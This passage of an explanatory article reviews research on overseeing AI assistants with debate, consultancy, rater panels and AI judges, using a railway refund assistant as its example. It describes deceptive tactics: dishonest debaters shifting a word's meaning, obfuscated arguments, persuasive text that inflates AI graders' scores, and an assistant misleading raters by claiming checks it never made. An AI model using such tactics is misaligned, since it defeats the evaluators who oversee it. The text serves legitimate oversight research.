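1. Both systems write an opening statement without seeing the other's. One quotes rule 12 and the other quotes rule 87.
2. Each system answers the other, and the rater can question both. The first system says that rule 87 applies only to flexible tickets. The second points to the words "any ticket".
3. The rater decides.

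The consultant didn't lie, and a rater could have exposed the omission by asking about cancelled trains. In the debate, the rater didn't have to think of that question.

### Debates about stories the judge hadn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both procedures with people as debaters and consultants. The 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, argued over difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories and saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. They could ask questions and chose when to stop.

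Judges gave a probability for each answer, and received a score for the probability *p* they had put on the correct one, minus a small charge for each of the *t* times they asked for another round:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

The scoring penalized judges for being confident and wrong. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% would score −1, while one who said 80% would score −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong, before the penalty for extra rounds.

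Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their average score was −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy. They lost points for extra rounds and confident mistakes, so although they were right more often than chance when they questioned a human consultant, they would have scored higher on average by saying at the start that they had no idea.

The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI systems as the debaters and consultants, on questions from the same collection. Both procedures limited the arguments to 900 words. People judging without help were right 60% of the time.

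| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% |

The GPT-4 row is the exception, and Michael and colleagues found a likely reason in the consultancies. People arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so its judges had less need of an opposing debater. GPT-4 also debated poorly, often repeating quotations and failing to respond to the other side. Evaluators shouldn't count on this weakness now that AI systems can out-persuade champion debaters.

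Khan and colleagues tested the effect of more persuasive arguments by having models generate up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the improvement helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, so these comparisons don't show that people would respond the same way. In the earlier experiment, judges were less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

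Michael and colleagues also examined the cases in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence or used it badly, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. In a quarter of the failed debates, judges stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring at least one round of replies.

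### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people already disagreed, rather than an unfamiliar science-fiction story about which they were unlikely to have strong feelings. Before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether specific claims were true. The reference answers came from scientific papers.

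Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The difference between the procedures was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and a non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics. Sceptics improved by about 7 points after debates, much like everyone else, but they also improved by 5 points after consultancies, while people with mainstream views got worse.

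The consultancy results show how much one persuasive adviser can do in either direction:

| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant defended | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. Consultants were better at correcting judges' mistakes than at causing them, but not by enough to make consultancy useful when the consultant was wrong half the time.

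Confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancies. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the score after consultancies and only slightly worse than the score after debates.

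### When the system is usually right

In all these experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. This gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, but it also makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only about half the time. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, a judge who always trusted it would be too.

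Suppose the railway's assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Judges in the 2023 experiment accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted about 88% of the right ones. We can apply those rates to the assistant's answers, and assume that after a debate judges would choose correctly 84% of the time, whether the assistant was right or wrong.

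| How the rater decides | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers approved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Consultancy | 108 | 40 | 148 |
| Debate | 144 | 16 | 160 |

Debate catches the most wrong answers but also leads to the most mistakes overall. Real raters who knew that the assistant was usually right would probably reject fewer good answers, so the figures are only illustrative. An evaluator shouldn't judge a procedure by overall accuracy alone, because the rater who never checks anything has the highest overall accuracy in the table.

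In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested raters in this more realistic situation. They told 192 people that a model was usually but not always correct, and gave each four difficult questions, three of which the model had answered correctly. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

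People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75%. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. These people also moved less towards the model's answer overall, with no significant evidence that this difference depended on whether the model was right. The second argument may therefore have made them more cautious about the model without making them much better at recognising its mistakes. Their final probabilities were also less accurate, as measured by Brier score, than those of people who hadn't read the arguments.

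Checking the answer independently didn't solve the problem either. In a larger experiment in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to investigate. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without.

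After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many took finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Experts later judged that only 39% of the model's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would have helped a non-expert find the truth.

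These results don't show that a full debate would fail, because nobody in either experiment saw two systems answer each other. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which one or two turns of argument also didn't significantly improve people's answers about stories, though those judges could skim the story themselves. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges in which any such procedure beat a leading model that was free to choose its own answer. They recommend using such a model, an arrangement called open consultancy, as the standard of comparison.

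### When the honest side loses

Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) looked for cases where this fails. In their experiments, people debated tricky questions, mostly about physics, and the dishonest debaters found several ways to win.

One way was to use a word with two meanings and choose between them later. Suppose a system says that passengers on "delayed" trains get a full refund. If its opponent shows that a particular train left on time, the system says that "delayed" meant arriving late. If the opponent shows that the train arrived on time, the system says that it meant leaving late. The opponent can spend the whole debate refuting a meaning that the system then says it didn't intend.

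Barnes and Christiano's answer was a form of cross-examination. The opponent asks a copy of the system from the moment it made the claim, "What do you mean by delayed?" The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that will be convenient later. This is fairly easy with AI systems because the evaluator can rerun the model on the transcript up to that point.

Cross-examination in court has no such device, and Damaska warns that it can make an honest witness's reliable testimony look doubtful. He quotes an American judge who called it "equally lethal for heroes and villains". An opponent who asks the assistant ten hostile questions may likewise make a rater doubt a correct answer. The evaluator can limit cross-examination to questions about what a claim means and what evidence supports it.

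Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the other main problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a fatal error somewhere, but neither side can say where. Suppose the argument has 60 plausible-looking steps and there is time to examine three. If the opponent has to choose them at random, the chance of finding the error is 5%. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be able to say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a correct argument of the same length.

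The judge then has no good rule to follow. Accepting any argument that the opponent can't refute lets the dishonest debater win, but rejecting every argument that nobody can fully check throws out correct answers that need long explanations. Michael and colleagues rarely saw this problem, probably because a short quotation can often settle a question about a story. They suggest letting judges say they are unsure, so that a confusing debate at least doesn't lead to a confident mistake.

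Breaking the argument into smaller parts doesn't remove the problem. The UK AI Security Institute explains that a dishonest debater can easily split a question up in a way that is very hard for an honest one to untangle. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a procedure meant to remove this advantage, but their work is theoretical and they didn't test it on human raters.

An honest case can also fail because the system assigned to argue it doesn't believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They treated an answer as a model's belief if it stayed the same when they reworded the question. The models then argued both sides before an AI judge, and won more often when they defended their own view.

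This favours the truth only when the model's belief is true. If two copies of the railway's assistant misread rule 87, the copy defending the correct reading may argue less convincingly. Carro and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy because their questions had no correct answers. When another model compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's belief, it generally rated those that went against the belief as clearer and more relevant, so the advantage didn't come from arguments that looked better.

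### When to add an opponent

An opponent is most useful when the rater can't examine all the evidence but can recognise the decisive piece when they see it. Complicated refund questions are an example, because the rules are long but one sentence may settle the matter. An opponent adds little when the rater can check the answer directly, for example by looking up the time of the last train. Answers that depend on a long chain of reasoning are the riskiest, since the opponent and the rater may both miss a flaw.

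The railway company should give both systems the same documents, the same word limit and a tool that verifies quotations. It should remove flattery and boasts from both sides' statements, because the opposing system can also use them to win raters over. Both systems should submit each round's statement before seeing the other's, because the side that spoke last in the 1972 experiment had more influence on the verdict. Carro and colleagues found a similar advantage with their AI judge.

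To find out whether the opponent helps, the company can repeat its test with gold-labelled answers and give an opponent to a randomly chosen half of the raters. Both groups need the same amount of time, because raters may judge an answer better simply by spending longer on it.

Here are two possible results, with the same starting point as in the company's earlier test:

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | *d*′ | *c* |
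|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Opponent, result A | 78% | 15% | 1.81 | 0.13 |
| Opponent, result B | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | 0.28 |

In result A, raters have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In result B, they approve far fewer wrong answers, but only because they have become stricter overall. The company could probably get much the same effect as in result B more cheaply by telling raters to approve fewer answers.

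The transcripts can show why an opponent isn't helping. If it objects just as forcefully to right answers as to wrong ones, its objections don't help raters tell them apart. If it keeps missing the rule that made an answer wrong, it is too weak or shares the assistant's misunderstanding, and the company should try a different model or a member of staff who knows the fares. That person shouldn't also set the gold labels because, according to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), arguing one side of a case skews people's own view towards that side. Someone who has been attacking the assistant's answers may sincerely come to believe that more of them are wrong.

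## Using panels, votes and deliberation

A single rater may miss the sentence that settles the question, even after hearing an opponent. The railway company could instead give each answer to seven raters and accept the majority's decision. This helps more if the seven make different mistakes.

### Seven raters with the same blind spot

Suppose each rater judges an answer correctly with probability *p*, and one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's. For an odd number of raters *n*, the chance that most of them are right is:

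$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If seven raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87.4% of the time.

Now suppose the assistant misleads all seven raters on the same 20% of answers, perhaps by claiming to have checked a rule it never opened. If each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%, each must be right 87.5% of the time on the other answers (0.7/0.8). The majority is then right about 99.4% of the time on those answers and never on the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is about 79.5% (0.8 × 99.4%). Adding more raters can't raise it above 80%.

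| Raters | Majority right, unrelated mistakes | Majority right, all misled on the same 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.5% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 80.0% |

Evaluators can use gold labels to tell whether raters' mistakes are unrelated or have a common source, which they can't tell from individual accuracy. Seven raters with unrelated mistakes would all be wrong on only about 0.02% of answers. If unanimous mistakes are much more common than that, the raters share a source of error, though it may be a confusing fare rule rather than the assistant's manner.

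If the assistant's presentation is causing the raters' errors, changing what they see will help more than hiring more of them. Suppose four of the seven raters judge a neutral record and are as accurate on the misleading answers as on the others. The majority would then be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 99% if all seven used the neutral record.

Voting can also waste what one rater discovers. In the earlier example of the 20-claim report, a rater who checked five claims at random had a 25% chance of finding the error. With seven such raters, the chance that at least one finds it is 87%, but the chance that a majority does is only 7%. The raters who missed the error therefore usually outvote those who found it. To avoid this, raters have to share what they found before they decide.

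### When a group enlarges its members' bias

Jury research gives no general answer to whether groups are less biased than their members. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two, covering 15 kinds of bias. Groups made the bias worse somewhat more often than they reduced it, but neither happened consistently.

To explain the differences, they used a model that separates a group's starting opinions from the way it reaches a decision. For a panel of *n* raters deciding whether to approve an answer:

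$$P(\text{panel approves}) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{n-k}\, d_k$$

Here *a* is the share of individual raters who would approve, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the chance that a panel starting with *k* approvers ends up approving. Under majority rule, *d*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if *k* is more than half of *n* and 0 otherwise. If the panel adopted the view of one member picked at random, *d*<sub>k</sub> would be *k*/*n*, and the panel would be exactly as biased as its members.

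Majority rule enlarges a bias when opinion is evenly divided and shrinks it when opinion is lopsided. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with a 10-point bias that raises convictions from 45% to 55% in a close case, or from 5% to 15% in a weak one. Applied to seven raters judging wrong answers, the formula gives:

| Single raters who approve, plain → friendly version | Majorities of seven that approve | Rise in false approvals |
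|---|---|---|
| 5% → 15% | 0% → 1% | 1 point |
| 30% → 40% | 13% → 29% | 16 points |
| 45% → 55% | 39% → 61% | 22 points |

The middle row shows the rise that the railway company wanted to detect. The panel approves fewer wrong answers than a single rater in both versions, so it is still worth having. But the assistant's friendliness adds 16 points to the panel's false approval rate, compared with 10 for a single rater. If the company compares two assistants by panel verdicts, a difference in friendliness may therefore affect the result more than it would with single raters.

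This effect also casts doubt on a well-known experiment in which deliberation seemed to remove bias. In 1978, Kaplan and Miller showed mock jurors a re-enacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier if his own lawyer was the obnoxious one. After ten minutes of deliberation, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan believed that jurors had focused on the evidence while deliberating. But the case against the defendant was either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned the same way, and Kerr and colleagues point out that majority rule alone would have reduced the bias.

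Deliberation can also increase bias. *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (MacCoun, 1990) found that a defendant's looks affected mock jurors' judgements only after they had deliberated, when they shifted towards acquitting an attractive defendant. The closest parallel to a persuasive AI system is a lawyer making misleading arguments. Kerr and colleagues found only one study of this, in which groups were more easily swayed than individuals.

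### What discussion adds to a vote

Discussion helps most when one person can show the others their mistake. In simple mathematics problems, one member with the right answer can often convince the group. If pointing to rule 87 made a refund mistake just as obvious, seven raters would approve a wrong answer only if all of them had missed the rule.

However, an argument only has to seem right to spread through a group. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins in which groups of four worked on problems that tempt people to think two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Even when three members had avoided this mistake individually, the group made it 58% of the time. A panel could go wrong in the same way if the assistant gave one rater a plausible but false argument to repeat to the others.

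Deliberation in criminal juries usually favours acquittal. MacCoun and Kerr's 1988 review of mock-jury experiments found that a group of jurors arguing for acquittal was more likely to prevail than an equally large group arguing for conviction. Later studies of real juries found no such effect, or the reverse. *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* (Kerr and MacCoun, 2012) argued that the way these studies coded their data tended to hide the effect. Kerr and MacCoun corrected the coding in three of the studies and found the effect again, but it was weaker than in the laboratory. They suggest this is because evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided.

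The pull toward acquittal fits the rule that jurors may convict only if they have no reasonable doubt, since someone arguing for acquittal only has to raise a doubt. Requiring raters to cite a fare rule for every approval would give the railway's sceptical raters a similar advantage, but it would probably make the panel stricter with correct answers too.

Unanimity rules make approval harder still. In laboratory studies, juries that began with at least a two-thirds majority usually adopted the majority's verdict. The rest generally acquitted or hung (failed to agree). Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) set out to check these findings against real trials in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*. About 6% of criminal juries hang, according to Waters and Hans in *A Jury of One*.

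Raters who vote without talking can't persuade one another, so they would fail to agree far more often. If each approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, a panel of seven would approve:

| Votes needed to approve | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 13% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 3% |
| 7 of 7 | 21% | 0.02% |

Requiring five votes looks better than requiring all seven unless a wrong approval would be extremely costly.

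### The 2026 experiment with votes and discussion

AISI lists as open questions whether it helps to pool several raters' answers, to weight them by confidence, or to let raters talk before they decide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence on all three from 507 people.

Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had built a working quantum computer. Most participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others had a consultancy with a single copy. Afterwards, participants chose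 between the statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

Two of the groups that read a debate also had a discussion afterwards. In one, people typed messages to each other in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. In the other, each person exchanged arguments with two AI models that defended opposite sides.

| Group and stage | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
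|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate only | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Human discussion group: debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 → 66 |
| Human discussion group: discussion | 63.0% | 62.2% | 66 → 71 |
| AI discussion group: debate | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 → 71 |
| AI discussion group: discussion | 54.3% | 57.1% | 71 → 76 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the only significant change in accuracy in the table. Of the 92 people in that group, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. But the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the other two groups gained less from the same kind of debate. Across all three, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so 10 points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16.

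Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without making people more accurate. Only 80 people took part in it, so a modest effect on accuracy in either direction could have gone undetected. Their final accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 57.6% in the debate-only group, but that gap could also easily be chance.

Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. They may have learned something general about the topic, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

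After their experiment, Carro and colleagues simulated panel votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and working out what each group would have decided. Simple majorities were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% for weighted votes before the debate.

Most of that rise came from the debate. Individuals in the three groups were right 58.6% of the time after reading it. For three such people with unrelated mistakes, the majority formula predicts 62.8%, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45, but the resulting 65.3% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so these results can't show whether weighting helps.

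Human discussion did not improve accuracy. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, yet average confidence rose by 5 points. People in each discussion had read the same short debate, so they had little new information to share. Raters who had each checked a different part of a long report would have more to tell one another.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three or seven AI judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers instructed some judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and others to hold the false one. Judges with the true belief were the majority in half the panels and the minority in the rest.

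Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mostly voted according to these instructions. After reading the debate, panels in which most copies had the true belief voted correctly 95.5% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the other panels. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, but the researchers had deliberately created the kind of shared blind spot that keeps extra raters from helping.

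Making these judges reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Being outnumbered made a judge likely to conform, whether it was right or wrong.

Discussion worked better in panels that mixed five models and gave each judge a different persona. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, while accuracy in same-model panels of seven didn't change significantly (50.9% to 48.1%). Outnumbered judges in the mixed panels were more likely to correct a mistake than to abandon a right answer. Because the researchers varied the models and personas together, we can't tell which helped. They also didn't test voting without discussion in mixed panels.

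Confidence was a poor guide to which AI judge to trust. Judges instructed to hold a false belief were more confident when wrong than when right, because their wrong answers matched that belief.

### How the railway's panel should decide

The railway company's raters should vote privately before they talk, so that the company has a set of judgements they made without influencing one another. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises research suggesting that letting jurors discuss the evidence before formal deliberation could bias their verdicts.

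After the first vote, raters can exchange evidence instead of opinions:

1. Each rater lists the claims they checked, the rules they used and any error they found.
2. A member of staff combines the lists and sends them to everyone, without saying how anyone voted.
3. Raters check the reported errors and vote again.

This gives a rater who found a real mistake a chance to convince the other six and puts less pressure on anyone to join the majority. The company should keep both sets of votes. If raters approve more gold-labelled wrong answers in the second round than in the first, the exchange is doing harm.

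Giving each rater an equal vote is the safest default. A single persuasive adviser can raise raters' confidence without raising their accuracy, so weighting votes by confidence could give the most influence to the raters the adviser had reassured most. Confidence does contain some information, although the evidence here comes from debates. In one pooled sample from the human experiment, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

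A rater's record on gold-labelled answers is harder for the assistant to manipulate. If raters' mistakes are unrelated, and each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *p* is:

$$w = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one rater of the first kind would outvote five of the second. Because the weights differ so much, the company needs to measure each rater's accuracy well, and 20 gold-labelled answers per rater would not be enough.

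The company should also choose raters whose mistakes differ. Mistakes might differ more on a panel of ticket-office staff, frequent passengers and people who know consumer law than on one that varies only in age and region. The company can check by comparing raters' mistakes on gold-labelled answers. If two raters are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 9% of answers. If they are both wrong on 25%, the second rater adds very little. Shared mistakes may be most common on hard questions. *Propagation of Individual Bias Through Group Judgment* reports experiments in which majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but didn't reduce their bias on the most difficult ones.

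### Reviewing the verdict

American juries usually don't explain their verdicts, but judges who decide a case alone often do. Raters can write a sentence or two with each vote, naming the rule they relied on and the part of the answer it supports. A reviewer can check a reason like "Rule 87 covers cancelled trains" against the rules, but not one like "Clear and thorough". Raters can still copy the assistant's explanation or invent a reason afterwards, so written reasons don't prove careful thought. The company can catch some copying by comparing the rater's wording with the assistant's.

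A second panel should then use neutral records to judge a random sample of the answers, without knowing the first panel's verdicts. If the first panel approved 1,000 answers and the second rejects 12 of the 100 it judges, the company can estimate that the second panel would reject about 12% of all the approved answers, give or take 6 percentage points. Even if the second panel rejected none of the 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

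The second panel should also see some answers that the first one rejected, because the direction of disagreement can show which panel is more lenient. *Judge Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* describes how Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in criminal trials of the 1950s what they would have decided without a jury. Judges and juries mostly agreed, but when they disagreed, it was usually the jury that acquitted and the judge who would have convicted. If the railway's second panel rejects 15 of 100 approvals but approves only 3 of 100 rejections, the first panel was probably more lenient. Agreement between the panels is less informative, because both may have missed the same rule.

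Sometimes the company will have to discard ratings. In court, a judge can declare a mistrial when a fair verdict has become impossible, and a new jury may then hear the case. The company could write a similar rule before collecting any votes, stating what would trigger it, how much data to remove and who decides. For example, it could discard a rater's whole session if the developer had contacted them, but only a single rating if a page had failed to load. The person applying the rule shouldn't know which assistant will benefit.

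Discarding ratings is common and can change a result. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance people's starting beliefs. Suppose two assistants each win 50 of 100 votes, and the company then removes 20 votes that raters cast too quickly. If 14 of those votes were for assistant B, assistant A now has 44 of the remaining 80, or 55%. Removing them may be right, but anyone who set the time limit after seeing the votes could have used it to decide the winner. The company should publish the result both with and without the discarded votes.

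The rule shouldn't exclude raters simply for disagreeing with the majority, because when an error is hard to find, they may be the only ones who found it. Gold-labelled answers are a fairer test of carelessness than disagreement, which some organisers use. If a panel splits four to three, the company can treat the result as undecided and send the answer to staff who know the fare rules.

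## Replacing human raters with AI judges

Staff who know the fare rules are expensive, so the railway company may want an AI model to judge the answers instead. Developers already use models to score other models and to supply the reward in training. A model doesn't get bored or feel awkward about giving a low mark. If it also has no feelings that a charming assistant could appeal to, it should be harder to influence than a person.

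### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Flattery appears to have little effect on AI judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to several hundred wrong solutions to maths problems and had 14 language models score them from 0 to 5. The maths stayed the same, so any rise in the score was undeserved. In the detailed results for four of the judges, flattery raised scores by an average of only about 0.4%.

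Other techniques raised scores more. Claims that the judge had approved similar reasoning before raised them by about 3.2% on the same measure. The largest single rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average score on one set of problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. Some claims backfired, such as when GPT-4o lowered its scores by 3–7% because a solution included a claim that most people agreed with it. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Telling one judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others.

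These effects are small compared with the judges' ordinary leniency. Every solution contained a deliberate mistake, yet GPT-4o, the strictest of the four judges, gave them averages of 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5 before anyone added a persuasive sentence. Some solutions may have deserved partial credit, but an evaluator who wants to keep wrong answers out should worry about leniency first.

### Explanations that support a wrong answer

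An ordinary explanation can influence a judge more than flattery does. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can read images as well as text by using them as judges. The judges saw 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answers fixed and varied the accompanying explanation, which could be a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques.

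| Explanation | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

On average, the judges became more willing to approve answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because they approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the extra false approvals.

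The persuasive arguments did no more harm than the plain justifications. Cai and colleagues also had three models rate how rhetorical each argument was. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate (0.00) with how much rejections of wrong answers fell. The railway company therefore can't protect an AI judge just by deleting boasts and compliments, and may have to remove the explanation too.

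Part of the problem was that the judges could, on average, answer only 52% of the questions themselves. But on 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still reduced their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, but explanations misled Luna in a separate test about objects in photographs. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average but unevenly, raising one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowering another's by 1.0.

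### When more detail leads to more rejections

A month earlier, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had reported nearly the opposite problem in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five models judged whether an assistant's restaurant recommendations met a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the judge could always see a review that showed this. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its work. In the longest account, which had eight steps, the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that the wrong recommendations broke.

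The judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however detailed the account was. But when reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations that the judges rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest one. The rate for the worst judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less. In about 60% of these mistaken rejections, the judge's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews reduced Qwen's rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%, but for Qwen and two other models, more detail still led to more mistaken rejections.

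The experiments differ in several ways, so the reason for the opposite results is uncertain. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and gave them the decisive evidence as text. In their experiment, the assistant's account mostly asserted that it had checked things, whereas the explanations in the image experiment gave reasons for the answer. A judge that can find the contradicting fact needs an explanation less, and each extra claim is one more it may be unable to confirm. Nobody has tested whether this is why the results differ. The company should therefore measure how its own judge treats right and wrong answers, with and without the assistant's explanation.

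### Arguing with a judge after its verdict

An AI judge can also reverse its decision if someone replies to it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each judged which answer was better in 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the question, 2 of 200 decisions changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when they sent a message favouring the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of decisions reversed. The figure was 74% when the message said experts disagreed with the judge. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them.

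Every challenge favoured the rejected answer, so this test couldn't show whether judges were following the message or just abandoning a decision that someone had questioned. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's first decision. Judges changed 19.4% of their decisions. They ended up with the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. The challenges led judges to change decisions but didn't, on balance, steer them towards the favoured answer.

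The second test also shows that 49% isn't a general rate. About half of its challenges opposed the judge's first verdict. If 49% of those had succeeded, about 24% of all verdicts would have changed from these challenges alone, but only 19.4% changed in total. Both judges are fairly old models. Even so, a judge that gives the same verdict every time may still change it when challenged, so the company should record the first verdict and not let the assistant reply.

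### AI advocates before AI judges

Courts can't avoid persuasion this way, because they have to hear both parties. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), an article in the Gazette of the Law Society of Ireland, describes simulated trials in which AI advocates argued before AI judges. The article is based on *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026).

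The researchers took 15 American, English and Irish appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 models or model versions acted as judges in 24,000 trials. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each would have won about half the time if the quality of the arguments had made no difference. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58–71% of trials on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of trials.

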